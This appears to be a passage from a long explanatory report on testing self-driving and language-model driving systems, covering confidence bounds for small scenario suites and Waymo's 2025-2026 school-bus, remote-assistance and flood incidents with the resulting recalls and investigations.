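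Extra training raised one model's rate of braking for the child dummy from 0 to 0.64. But in the control runs, where there was no reason to brake, the model braked every time (a rate of 1.0), both before and after the training. This makes it hard to credit the model with recognising anything, although 0.64 alone would look like solid progress at recognising a child.

The best-known school-bus demonstrations come from the Dawn Project, a campaign group founded by the software executive Dan O'Dowd. In Austin in June 2025, the group had a Tesla drive towards a school bus that had stopped with its lights flashing, while someone pulled a child-sized dummy into the road. The car repeatedly passed the bus and hit the dummy.

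This design is open to reasonable objections. O'Dowd's company sells software to carmakers, so he is not a neutral tester. The Tesla was using a driver-assistance system that requires an attentive human, which makes it a poor stand-in for a driverless taxi. The organisers also chose when the dummy appeared, which can make a collision unavoidable. A car at 40 km/h that reacts in half a second and brakes hard, at 8 metres per second squared, needs about 13 metres to stop, so even an excellent system will hit a dummy that appears 10 metres ahead.

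The timing doesn't excuse passing the bus, though, because the duty to stop begins when the lights start flashing, well before any child steps out. A better demonstration would score the two events separately, publish every run, and include runs with the bus's lights off to check that the car doesn't stop for every bus.

An ambulance is harder to stage because the test needs other traffic that moves out of the way. One compromise is to surround real cars on real roads with virtual traffic, as in the Chinese competition that Jian and colleagues monitored. The car then uses its real brakes and must react in real time, although the ambulance is simulated.

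### What simulators leave out

A human driver often hears an ambulance before seeing it. CARLA's benchmark permits cameras, laser scanners, radar, satellite positioning, a motion sensor and a speedometer, but no microphone, so its scores don't reflect whether a system can respond to the sound of a siren.

Tests on simulated images can understate or overstate how well a model performs on real streets. In the Louisiana study, GPT-4o read 38 of 40 traffic lights correctly on real American streets, but 17 in the simulated town Town10HD and all 40 in another, Town01. A developer who had tested it in only one of these towns would have either rejected it or thought it perfect.

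Simulated drivers are a further weakness. In many benchmarks, the other vehicles follow a script that fixes their movements and timing. Zhu and colleagues' simulator gives vehicles rules of behaviour instead. At one setting, the ambulance's siren is off and other cars drive normally. At the next, they change lanes to let the ambulance through if there is room, and at the highest they pull to the side and wait. A car that can't move yet tries again later, so delays and half-cleared lanes arise from the traffic. But all the cars follow the same policy at a given setting, so no driver panics and stops in front of the ambulance, or follows it through the gap to save time.

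*DriveE2E* (2025) replays real traffic, recorded by roadside sensors, in digital copies of the same intersections in CARLA. This preserves the hesitation and discourtesy of real drivers. However, a vehicle that only repeats a recorded path cannot react to the car under test. If that car pulls over for an ambulance where no car stopped in the recording, the vehicle behind may hit it.

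## What a perfect score on thirty scenarios supports

The basic result of a test suite is a count of passes, whether the suite uses text, video or a simulator. The UCLA system passed all 30 of its written scenarios. A car must also handle other situations, so the score matters mainly as evidence of how the system would do on scenarios that the researchers did not write. Thirty passes are weaker evidence of this than readers might infer from "100%".

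### If the scenarios were random draws

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats test questions as random draws from a much larger, unseen population of questions. For a driving suite, this population might be every situation in Boston traffic to which a special rule applies. In the simplest, ideal case, the scenarios are drawn independently and at random from this population. If the system gets a share *p* of the population wrong, its chance of passing *n* scenarios in a row is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

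To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with a perfect score, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

For *n* = 30, *p* is 1 − 0.05^(1/30), or 9.5%, so the true accuracy could be as low as 90.5%. If it were any lower, a perfect score would occur less than 5% of the time. This is a one-sided 95% bound. A two-sided interval allows 2.5% for error at each end, which lowers the bound to 88.4%.

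The rule of three is a shortcut that puts *p* at about 3/*n*. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and, for small *p*, the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p*. For 30 scenarios it gives 10%, close to the exact 9.5%. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons who reported a series of operations without a single complication. Drug-safety specialists use it for side effects that never appeared in a trial, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

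The table applies the exact calculation to three of the UCLA results.

| Result | Score | One-sided 95% lower bound | Two-sided 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 of 30 written scenarios | 100% | 90.5% | 88.4% to 100% |
| 32 of 35 nuScenes samples | 91.4% | 79.3% | 76.9% to 98.2% |
| 20 of 20 rule searches | 100% | 86.1% | 83.2% to 100% |

A system that never fails and one that passed by luck both have a bound of 90.5% after 30 passes, so the bound is not an estimate of how often a system succeeds. The bounds are much weaker for single topics, which have fewer scenarios. DriveReg has five Boston scenarios on roadway construction, and a system that passed all five could still be wrong in 45% of such situations.

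The usual textbook formula understates this uncertainty. It adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors from the score, where the standard error is √(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*) for a score *s* on *n* scenarios. At a perfect score the standard error is zero, so the interval has no width. For 32 of 35, the interval runs up to an impossible 100.7%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) simulated 80,000 small tests and found that the formula usually makes the error bars too short. Even with 100 questions, its "95%" intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. The paper recommends the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one, which put the lower end for 30 of 30 at 88.6% and 88.8%. Both are close to the table's 88.4%, so the choice among sound methods makes little difference here.

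Stronger claims need far more scenarios, all of them passed.

| Failure rate to rule out (95% confidence) | Scenarios needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |

A single failure along the way raises the third figure from 2,995 to about 4,700.

Other evidence can reduce these numbers. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) uses conservative Bayesian inference to combine test results with what engineers already know about a vehicle. Before the test, engineers state how confident they are that the system meets a target. The method then assumes the least favourable distribution of failure rates that fits this statement. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) suggests basing this confidence on simulations and checks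 of the safety subsystems.

Zhao and colleagues developed the method for road miles, but the arithmetic also works for scenarios. Suppose engineers are 90% confident that a system fails at most once in 10,000 scenarios, and they want to be 95% confident that it fails less than once in 1,000. They need about 830 passes in a row, instead of the 2,995 they would need without that earlier confidence. Thirty passes would raise their confidence only from 90% to 90.2%. Almost all of that confidence would still come from the earlier evidence, so that evidence needs at least as much scrutiny as the suite.

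### The gain from adding the rules

When Cai and colleagues ran GPT-4o without the retrieved rules, it missed about seven of the 30 decisions.

The 23 scenarios that both systems got right provide no evidence about which is better. In the other seven, only the full system was right. If the rules made no difference, each of these seven would have been equally likely to favour either system, like a coin toss. The chance that all seven would favour the same one is

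2 × (1/2)⁷ = 0.016

This is the exact paired test, also called the sign test. By the usual 0.05 threshold, the result is unlikely to be chance.

The improvement on these items is therefore better supported than the claim of near-perfect accuracy. Both systems were tested on the same 30 scenarios, so the comparison doesn't require them to represent Boston traffic. The size of the improvement is much less certain. Miller's formula for paired differences gives a range of 8 to 39 points for the 23-point gain, and Bowyer and colleagues found that such formulas understate the uncertainty in small tests.

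One error in the answer key could also undo the finding. If the key is wrong about one of the seven scenarios and GPT-4o's answer was correct, the count would be six to one. The chance of a result at least that lopsided would be 0.125, which is too high to be convincing.

The UCLA search, which matches by meaning, succeeded in eight scenarios where BM25 failed, and BM25 never succeeded where the UCLA search failed. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of a split this uneven would be 0.008. This is good evidence that searching by meaning worked better on these scenarios, though its success rate on new ones could be as low as 86%.

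### Scenarios that are not random draws

The researchers hand-picked the scenarios for their likely difficulty, whereas all of the bounds above assume random selection. If the scenarios are harder than most situations covered by special rules, a perfect score understates the system's ability. But the researchers also had to be able to find and label an answer for each scenario, which may make the set easier than the situations a car meets. Survey statisticians can correct for oversampling difficult cases when they know how likely each case was to enter the sample. Those probabilities don't exist for hand-picked scenarios, so nobody can calculate a correction.

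The mix of items can change a score enormously. On DriveCombo, Ma and colleagues found that GPT-5 Pro's accuracy fell with each step in difficulty:

| Type of question | GPT-5 Pro |
|---|---|
| One rule | 87% |
| Two compatible rules about fixed features, such as signs | 84% |
| Two compatible rules about other road users | 72% |
| One compatible rule of each kind | 70% |
| Two conflicting rules | 44% |

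This model's expected score would be 83% on a suite with 27 single-rule items and three conflicts, but 48% on one with three single-rule items and 27 conflicts. Both figures would be correct, but a reader who saw only the totals could mistake a difference between suites for a difference between models.

The system's answers about one scenario are not independent, because they rely on the same description and search. If the search misses the school-bus rule, for example, the system may mislabel every action in a school-bus scenario. Treating the 76 scenario-action pairs as independent tests would therefore overstate the lower bound, raising it from 90.5% to 96.1%.

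Miller describes the same problem in reading tests, which ask many questions about each passage. On one such test, with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, allowing for this grouping tripled the standard error, so the test was about as informative as one with a ninth as many independent questions. His correction doesn't work on a perfect score, because it is calculated from how far each answer differs from the average, and here none does. The cautious choice is to count scenarios instead of pairs, which brings the bound back to 90.5%.

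Suppose the 30 scenarios tested only 15 rules, two scenarios each, and the system always passed both scenarios for a rule or failed both. The suite would then contain only 15 independent tests, and the lower bound would fall to 82%. Checking every condition of the school-bus rule takes at least five scenarios, which give good evidence about that rule but little about the others. A writer with room for 30 scenarios therefore has to choose between testing six rules thoroughly and testing 30 rules once each.

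Failures can be related too. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extends conservative Bayesian inference to this case, with autonomous vehicles as an example. A vehicle needs more testing to restore confidence after consecutive failures than after the same number of isolated ones, but a count of failures doesn't show which kind occurred.

The developers of a system like UCLA's must choose the wording of its instructions, the similarity threshold for the search and the number of sentences to keep. Neither the 2024 paper nor the main text of its successor describes a separate set of scenarios for making these choices. If developers adjust these settings until the system gets the test scenarios right, the score partly reflects that adjustment.

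Developers can report a misleading perfect score without intending to cheat. A system that is right 90% of the time has a 4% chance of passing all 30 random scenarios. If developers tried 20 versions, each 90% accurate and independent of the others, there would be a 58% chance that at least one got a perfect score. Real versions of one system resemble each other, so the true chance is lower, but reporting only the best version still inflates the result.

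The remedy is to hold back some scenarios until the system is finished. Ma and colleagues did this when they trained five smaller models on 80% of their driving questions and tested them on the rest. Training, step-by-step reasoning and retrieval together raised the models' average scores by 22 to 30 points, compared with only 4 to 7 points for reasoning and retrieval without training. The training material included every individual rule, so even this test measures performance on new questions about familiar rules. To test the models on unfamiliar rules, the researchers would have had to hold back whole rules too.

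### Five runs of the same test

For DriveReg, Cai and colleagues repeated their experiments with five random seeds and reported a margin after each score. A language model's answer can vary from run to run because the model chooses its words partly at random, and the seed controls that choice. On the hard scenarios, GPT-4o with the retrieved rules labeled compliance correctly in 95% ± 1% of cases.

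This margin measures how much the score changes when the model answers the same scenarios again. It can't measure how much the score would change with different scenarios, since all five runs used the same ones. The two sources of variation add up:

total variance = variance from the choice of scenarios + variance between runs

A system that always gave the same answers would have a margin of zero on any suite, however small or unrepresentative.

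The three cities have 60 hard scenarios between them. If the labels within a scenario tend to be right or wrong together, the standard error at an accuracy of 0.95 is roughly √(0.95 × 0.05/60), or 2.8 points, almost three times the reported margin. Cai and colleagues also give p-values of 0.0042 for the normal scenarios and 0.0035 for the hard ones, but the main text does not identify the test. If the test compared runs, the p-values leave out the same uncertainty as the margin.

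Running each scenario more times can't remove the uncertainty that comes from the choice of scenarios. Miller gives an example in which the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across the questions. Averaging five runs per question cuts the total variance of the score by just over half. Even unlimited runs would cut it by only two thirds, because the remaining third comes from the choice of questions.

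The repeated runs are still useful because averaging over them makes it easier to tell two models apart. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) compared many pairs of models on the same questions and found that variation between runs was typically larger than variation from the choice of questions. Wang notes that variation between runs is the only kind that matters when the aim is to master a fixed set of questions, such as the published questions of a driving knowledge test, which a learner can memorise. A self-driving car will meet situations that are not on any list, so its developers need to know about both kinds of variation.

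### When every system passes

A perfect score also leaves no room for improvement. The table shows how often systems of different quality would pass 30 randomly drawn scenarios.

| True accuracy | Chance of passing all 30 |
|---|---|
| 90% | 4% |
| 95% | 21% |
| 99% | 74% |
| 99.9% | 97% |

A system with 99% accuracy makes ten times as many mistakes as one with 99.9%, but both will usually score 100% on thirty scenarios. Because of this ceiling effect, the suite would probably show no progress if a developer improved the first system to match the second.

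Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a test saturated when the top systems score close to the best result so far and too close to each other to tell apart reliably. They rated 29 of 60 text benchmarks as highly or very highly saturated. Tests with more questions were less saturated. Keeping the questions secret made no clear difference, but only four of the 60 tests had secret questions.

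Akhtar and colleagues' index of saturation is exp(−*R*²), where *R* is the gap between the best and fifth-best systems' scores divided by the standard error of that gap. An index of 1 means that the systems are indistinguishable. They calculate the standard error using the square root of the number of questions, so that very large tests don't dominate their comparison. On DriveReg's 300 normal scenarios, the five best safety scores among systems with the retrieved rules range from 0.94 to 0.98, which gives an index of 0.69, just below the threshold of 0.7 for high saturation. Using 300 itself instead of its square root would give an index of almost zero.

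Akhtar and colleagues found the same sensitivity in their own data. When they switched to the actual number of questions, only 18% of benchmarks stayed in the same category, though the ranking changed little. The index is therefore more useful for comparing tests than for deciding whether a test is exhausted. DriveReg can probably still separate some systems, but the best one can gain at most two more points on the normal scenarios.

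Akhtar and colleagues point out that saturation, where every system scores high, may also mean that the systems have mastered the skill, if the test covers it well. This is the desired result when a test sets a minimum standard. A licensing authority, for example, would be glad if every applicant knew the school-bus rule. Thirty scenarios cannot show mastery of traffic law as a whole, because they leave out most of its rules and exceptions.

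### What a single failure can show

Small suites are much better at disproving claims than at proving them. If a developer claims that its system stops for every school bus when the law requires it, one clear failure is enough to disprove the claim, while no number of passes can prove it. The failed scenario only has to fall under the claim and have a correct answer key, so it can be unusual or hand-picked.

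Claims about rates are harder to disprove. If a system is right 99.9% of the time, the chance of at least one failure in 30 random scenarios is 3%, so a single failure is fairly strong evidence against the claim. If the scenarios were hand-picked, the developer can reasonably reply that the 99.9% referred to ordinary driving. The developer therefore has to specify which situations the claim covers before a suite can test it.

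Fixed suites are also good at catching regressions, which are faults that a software update introduces into behaviour that used to work. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) notes that reliability need not improve steadily from version to version, and concludes that each version needs some road testing. A written suite can't replace that testing, but developers can run it before every release with little effort. If the old version passed the school-bus item and the new one fails it, the developer knows which behaviour to investigate. The lack of random sampling matters little here, because the developer is comparing two versions on the same item.

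Repeated runs are especially useful for catching faults that an update introduces. If an update makes a system fail a scenario one time in five, a single run has a 20% chance of revealing the fault, while ten independent runs have an 89% chance.

A regression suite gradually becomes worse evidence about new situations, because developers fix the failures it reveals and test the fixes on the same scenarios. To estimate how well the system handles situations it has not seen, they need scenarios they have not used for development. Changes in the law also make it harder to compare versions of the system. After a revision such as the Massachusetts manual's in April 2026, a changed answer may be a new fault or the first correct response to a new rule.

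## School buses: a known rule that robotaxis still broke

In August 2025 Waymo released a software update that, by its own account, introduced a fault in its driverless taxis. Cars that had stopped for a school bus, or were about to, drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing. Waymo knew the rule, since its 2017 list of required behaviours covered school buses. A written item like the UCLA one would probably have missed the fault, because the item ends once the car has chosen to stop.

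### Stopping and then driving on

The first incident to attract attention took place in Atlanta on September 22, 2025. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the notice that opened a federal investigation, describes a Waymo car that came out of a side street on the right of a bus that had its lights flashing and stop arm extended. The car stopped, then steered around the front of the bus, passed close to students getting off, and drove away along the bus's other side.

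Waymo explained the fault that December in a recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars already had a feature that makes them move if they seem to be blocking a priority vehicle, such as a public bus or school bus. The release of August 20 changed how the software predicts what other road users are about to do. With the new predictions, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on to clear the way. Waymo rolled out the release widely in mid-September, and the first such event that it knows of happened on September 22.

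Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on autonomous vehicle safety for about 30 years, doubts that this is the full explanation. In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, he points out that many of the videos show a car that never visibly stops or even slows, and that in at least one the car stopped only when it was almost past the bus. He adds that a bus with its door open isn't about to move, so nobody needs to clear a path for it.

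Waymo's comments also suggest more than one problem. The company said the Atlanta car could not see the bus's lights or stop sign (Korosec, 2025, *Feds ask Waymo about robotaxis repeatedly passing school buses in Austin*). A text item can't reveal that failure of perception, but a test with camera images from the side street might have exposed it. The fault described in the recall filing is different, because it can appear after the car has seen the bus and responded correctly.

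### The fix and the violations that followed

Waymo's engineers found the cause in October, while looking into why the cars were passing buses more often. On October 30 the company decided to release a fix ahead of its normal schedule, and it installed the fix on all affected cars between November 5 and 17. The updated software no longer ranks clearing the way above waiting for a school bus. The update also made other changes to how the cars behave around stopped buses.

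Most of the known violations come from Austin, where the school district has cameras on all 519 of its buses. The district discovered the problem only after the Atlanta case prompted it to check its footage, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. Similar violations could have gone unnoticed in cities without such cameras.

On November 20, the district's lawyers sent Waymo a letter, Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), listing 19 violations since the start of the school year, or about 1.5 a week. In one, the car drove past the bus moments after a student had crossed in front of it, while the student was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo take its cars off the streets from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m., but Waymo refused.

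Five of the 19 violations came after November 5, when Waymo had assured the district that the updates were in place. These five are weak evidence that the fix failed, because some cars did not get it until November 17. Violations after that date are stronger evidence. A Reuters report reproduced by the AI Incident Database describes one on December 1, two weeks after the last car received the update.

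On November 24, the head of NHTSA's defects office emailed Waymo to ask whether it had a suitable fix and would file a recall for it (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo decided on the recall on December 2, after reviewing how often human drivers pass school buses illegally. It said it considered the fixes sufficient and would not suspend service, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

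Waymo filed the recall on December 10. It covered 3,067 vehicles but didn't change any of them, because the remedy was the November update, which every affected car already had. Koopman counts the update and the recall as two failed fixes. The filing describes only one, but that fix did not end the violations.

In early December, the district lent Waymo a parking lot and seven school buses from different manufacturers. Waymo tested two cars there for four hours, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. The district's transport director said there were "another two or three violations" after the test.

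The session was probably too small to show that the problem was solved. Suppose each car approached a bus once every five minutes, for 96 approaches in all. Even if the cars had handled every one correctly, the failure rate could still have been as high as 3%. If the fault appeared once in 1,000 encounters, the session would have had only a 9% chance of revealing it. A parking lot also lacks the traffic that might make a car's software calculate that the car is in the way. Waymo described the session as data collection on "various light patterns and conditions", which sounds more like work to improve detection than a pass-or-fail test.

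By the middle of January the district had counted 24 violations, five more than it had counted by November 20. Excluding holidays, this period contained about five school weeks, so the rate had fallen from 1.5 violations a week to about one. The drop could easily be due to chance. At the old rate, five weeks would produce seven or eight violations on average, and five or fewer about a quarter of the time.

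### The wrong answer from the remote agent

In one of these violations, on January 12, 2026, a remote agent told a Waymo car that the vehicle ahead was not a school bus with active signals. According to the NTSB's preliminary account, the bus had stopped in the right lane of a five-lane street at about 7:55 a.m., in daylight and clear weather. The Waymo car, coming from the opposite direction, was the first vehicle to stop.

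Three cars then overtook the bus. The Waymo car sent its question to the remote agent in Novi, Michigan. Another car passed the bus before the agent answered "No". The Waymo car then drove past the bus, and so did the car behind it. Of the six vehicles that passed, the Waymo car is the only one the NTSB identifies as automated.

The November fix, which stopped the software from putting other vehicles' progress ahead of the duty to wait, may well have worked as intended here. Nothing in the NTSB's account suggests that the software classified the car as blocking traffic, and the car waited until a person gave it wrong information. Violations can still have other causes after one is fixed, so a count of violations after the fix can't show by itself whether the original fault remains.

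A tester who scored only the car's first decision would have marked it correct in this incident and in Atlanta. On January 12, the car at first did better than the human drivers who went past while it waited.

The NTSB is also examining an incident two days later involving a bus on a special-needs route. It then added a March 25 violation to the investigation, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin*. The final report seems unlikely before 2027, since Koopman expected the investigation to take 12 to 24 months from its start in January.

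### What the November 2026 query adds

On November 6, 2026, NHTSA closed its original investigation and opened a recall query, RQ26006, to assess whether the fix was adequate. The query covers 2,895 cars, nearly three quarters of Waymo's fleet (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, 2026). *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports NHTSA's finding that most of the incidents it identified happened after Waymo finished installing the fix.

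This can't describe only the violations that the Austin district had counted by mid-January, because at least 14 of those 24 happened on or before November 5. NHTSA must therefore have included incidents from elsewhere or ones that the district never counted. The agency keeps the total confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), which quotes the filing.

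The rate of incidents could also have fallen after the fix, even though most of them came after it. The faulty release was in wide use for only about two months before the fix was complete, while NHTSA's investigation continued for almost a year after that. People were also looking harder for violations by then. If there had been 20 incidents in the first two months and 30 in the next ten, most would have come after the fix even though the monthly rate had fallen from ten to three.

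Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March". If true, this is fairly good evidence of progress in Austin. There were about 20 school weeks between the end of March and early November. By the rule of three, no citations in that time means the rate was probably below 3/20, or 0.15 a week, which is a tenth of the rate in the district's November letter.

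But a citation requires somebody to record the violation and the police to act on it. On a street with no bus camera, a car could illegally pass a bus every week without Waymo ever receiving a citation. The November letter also counted violations rather than citations. NHTSA will presumably look at Waymo's own recordings, which are a much better basis for deciding whether the cars now wait for school buses.

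### Better than human drivers, or ten times worse?

Waymo said in January 2026 that its cars handle thousands of school-bus encounters a week better than human drivers do, according to Education Week (2026). In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman estimates that the cars are dramatically worse than human drivers, "perhaps 10x". Koopman's estimate is simple enough to check, but Waymo has not published the figures behind its claim.

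He divides Austin's 24 violations by the roughly 200 Waymo cars in the city, which gives 12%. For human drivers he gets about 1%, apparently by dividing the district's 7,000 or so violations by an area population of about 700,000. He rounds the resulting ratio of 12 down to ten.

The main weakness of this estimate is that it makes the comparison per car, although a robotaxi drives far more than a private car. NHTSA's figures of about two million miles a week and 2,000 cars work out to roughly 1,000 miles a week per Waymo car, while an ordinary American car covers about 220. Adjusting for mileage lowers Koopman's ratio from 12 to 2.7.

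Another adjustment would double the ratio. School Transportation News gives 7,000 human violations as a yearly figure, whereas the 24 Waymo violations happened in about half a school year. If 7,000 does cover a full year, only about 3,500 of the human violations belong in the comparison.

| Basis of comparison | If 7,000 violations cover half a school year | If they cover a full year |
|---|---|---|
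| Per car | 12 times the human rate | 24 times |
| Per mile, roughly | 2.7 times | 5.3 times |

A car can break this rule only when it meets a stopped school bus, so even a per-mile comparison isn't the right one. Robotaxis do most of their driving on city streets, where school buses stop, while private cars do much of theirs on highways. A Waymo car might meet more school buses per mile than a private car. But robotaxis also drive on evenings and weekends, when no school buses run.

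The missing number is the count of encounters in which the law required a car to stop. With it, the comparison would be straightforward:

violation rate = illegal passes / encounters that required a stop

NHTSA asked Waymo for something close to this in a letter dated December 3, *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025). It requested the number of times each car had encountered a stopped school bus. Neither side appears to have published the answer, and the encounters would still need sorting, because a school bus can stop without its red lights on or on the other side of a divided road.

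We can't calculate a failure rate from Waymo's figure of "thousands" of school bus encounters a week. That figure covers every city where Waymo operates, but the known violations come mostly from Austin, the one city with cameras on all its buses. Dividing Austin's violations by the national count would make the failure rate look far too low.

There is no such count for human drivers either. Stop-arm cameras record the vehicles that fail to stop, so the district knows how many drivers broke the rule but not how many obeyed it. If the buses' other cameras record continuously, the district could estimate how often human drivers fail to stop by counting the cars that waited and the cars that passed in a random sample of stops. The same videos would show how often Waymo's cars waited.

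Until somebody does this, the Austin figures still put a rough limit on how well Waymo's cars did compared with human drivers. In the comparison most favourable to Waymo, its cars committed 24 of about 7,000 violations, or one in 290. They would match the human rate only if they made up one in 290 of the cars that met stopped buses. By mileage, they made up only about one in 780, so to match the human rate, a Waymo car would have had to meet stopped school buses almost three times as often per mile as a private car. That is possible, but Waymo's cars more likely did worse than human drivers in Austin that autumn. The figures are too rough to show that they did ten times worse.

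The two sides may also be talking about different periods. Koopman's estimate includes the weeks before the update, whereas Waymo has stressed its improvement since then. Its cars could have been worse than human drivers in October 2025 and better by October 2026.

Human drivers set a low standard. Education Week notes that some of the videos show human drivers passing the bus along with the robotaxi. Koopman thinks the average driver is the wrong comparison. He would require a robotaxi to be at least as safe in each specific situation as a careful and competent driver, who stops for every school bus.

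He also points out that about 98% of the drivers the district cited in the first semester were not cited again. Waymo's cars kept repeating the violation because they all run the same software, which doesn't change when one car gets a ticket. Engineers have to change the code, but a good fix reaches every car within days.

### Testing the whole stop

A school-bus test item would have caught these faults only if it had continued after the car's first decision. In a simulator, the scenario should run until the bus has driven away, and the car should pass only if it stays stopped for as long as the law requires. The temporal formula for the school-bus rule already expresses this condition.

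NHTSA's letter to Waymo defines the behaviour under investigation as passing a school bus that is preparing to load or unload, is doing so, or is just finishing, and also as passing one at any time while its stop arm is out. A tester could check the car at each of these stages and vary the length of the stop from ten seconds to several minutes, since a wheelchair lift takes much longer than one child stepping off. In some runs, the last child should appear only after a long pause with nobody visible.

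A longer stop would still not be enough if the car had no reason to think it was in the way. Waymo's fault involved two features, one that moves the car aside for a city bus trying to pull out and one that makes it wait for a school bus. Each is good behavior on its own, and the car could have passed a separate test of each. The fault appears only when both features apply at once and the car follows the wrong one.

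To provoke this error, a tester would place the car where it might block the bus, such as at the front right corner, where the Atlanta car had stopped. Other runs could put a city bus or an ambulance behind the waiting car. The simulator would also have to use the software's own predictions. A written item that includes the fact that the bus has stopped to let off pupils reveals that the bus will stay where it is, which is what Waymo's software got wrong.

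The number of tests needed to cover every such combination grows quickly. A system with 20 features that can each command the car to move or wait has 190 pairs to test, before any variation in position or timing. A developer can shorten the list by starting with pairs that give opposite commands. Outside testers have a harder job because they may not know that the features exist. They could still have written a similar test by combining two traffic rules, for example by having an ambulance come up behind a car waiting for a school bus. Some of DriveReg's hard scenarios go partway toward combining rules like this.

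The timing of a test also matters. By Waymo's account, its software would have passed even the combined scenario in July 2025 but could have failed it in September, although nobody had changed the feature for priority vehicles. Waymo therefore needed to rerun its bus scenarios after a change to prediction as well as after changes to the school bus code.

Recorded encounters would suit this purpose unusually well because, although replayed traffic can't react to the car under test, the driver of a school bus that is letting children off has little reason to react. Waymo could run the old and new software on the same recordings and have engineers examine every case where the old version waits and the new one goes. If the new version failed in one encounter out of 1,000, about 3,000 recordings would give a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. The fleet has thousands of these encounters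 a week, so it could supply the recordings in two or three weeks at most. Waymo's recall filing doesn't explain how the fault got through its checks before release.

When NHTSA opened its investigation, it suspected that the problem was older than Waymo reported. The cars had driven more than 100 million miles, so it considered earlier incidents likely. Koopman finds the problem worrying whether it was old or new. If it was old, Waymo had either missed it or failed to act on it. If it was new, safe miles on earlier software had not predicted how the next version would behave around school buses.

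None of these tests would have caught the error of January 12, because they leave out the remote agent. A scenario that includes an agent needs a script for the agent's answer, and in some runs that answer should be wrong, late or missing. A late answer is the easiest to handle, because the car can safely wait for it at a school bus. Waymo told California's utilities commission, in a filing about a power cut, that its cars also wait at dark traffic signals until an agent responds.

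A wrong answer is harder to design for. The car could refuse to move while its cameras still detect an extended stop arm, but it asked the question on January 12 presumably because it was unsure what it saw. A car that never accepted "No" might wait indefinitely behind a parked bus. One compromise is to have a second agent confirm every "No", because a mistaken "No" can send the car past children, while a mistaken "Yes" usually just delays the passengers. If each agent were wrong 1% of the time and their errors were independent, both would be wrong once in 10,000 cases. In practice their errors would be related, since both would be looking at the same video.

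The remote assistance agents need testing too. Waymo could mix recorded scenes with known answers into the agents' ordinary work and measure how often they miss a bus with flashing lights, and whether they do worse when other cars are passing it. In its letter, NHTSA asks Waymo to describe the role of remote assistance around stopped buses and the criteria for letting a car proceed. A tester would need these details to write such a scenario.

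When a system fails one of these scenarios, its developer can keep it off the affected streets while engineers look for a fix. Koopman argues that Waymo should have treated stopped school buses as outside its operational design domain as soon as the violations began to accumulate. Its cars could then have avoided bus routes when school buses were running. He notes that school districts publish their stops and times, and that Austin's district has had a bus-tracking app since 2016.

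## Emergency vehicles, police signals, closed lanes and floods

Waymo did narrow its operational design domain for another hazard, flooded roads. On April 20, 2026, one of its empty cars came to floodwater on a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed down and kept going. The water swept it into a creek in San Antonio, according to *Waymos Recalled Over Risk They’ll Drive at Speed Into Freeway Construction Zones*. The same day, Waymo began keeping its cars away from fast roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding.

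Driver manuals also cover closed lanes, police signals, ambulances and dark traffic lights, and Waymo's cars mishandled all of these between December 2025 and November 2026. Written scenarios could have exposed some of these faults, but usually only if they included a detail that the manuals leave out.

### Slowing down for a flood

Driving manuals typically tell drivers to turn round rather than enter water whose depth they can't judge. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which covers 3,791 cars, Waymo describes a defect in which its cars slow but don't stop on faster roads after detecting a flooded lane they may be unable to cross. The company left the entry for the cause blank.

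The car in San Antonio detected the water but chose the wrong response, and written suites test that choice. A one-line item about water of unknown depth would therefore be a fair test. But the UCLA suite would probably have missed the fault because it has no option to stop. A labeler would have to mark slowing down as correct, and the car did slow down.

The speed limit matters too, because Waymo reports the defect only for faster roads, so an item set on a 25 mph street might not reveal it. Braking at a moderate 3 metres per second squared, a car needs 21 metres to stop from 25 mph and 53 metres from 40 mph, so on the faster road it has to recognise the flood from much farther away. Stopping on a fast road also risks a collision from behind. The software may have given that risk too much weight, but this is only a guess.

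The item should also leave the depth uncertain, since the car had detected only "potentially untraversable" water. Suppose that turning round adds ten minutes to a trip and that one flooded lane in 100 is deep enough to carry a car away. A fleet that always drove through would save about 17 hours of driving for every car it lost. Describing the water as too deep to cross would make the question easy, because it would no longer require weighing the delay against the risk.

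In May 2026, NHTSA told Waymo to file an amended report describing the final remedy, which was still under development. The interim remedy, weather restrictions and changes to the cars' maps, makes cars less likely to encounter a flood. It would not improve scores on hand-written flood scenarios, because a car that did encounter a flood would presumably make the same choice as before.

### Closed freeway lanes

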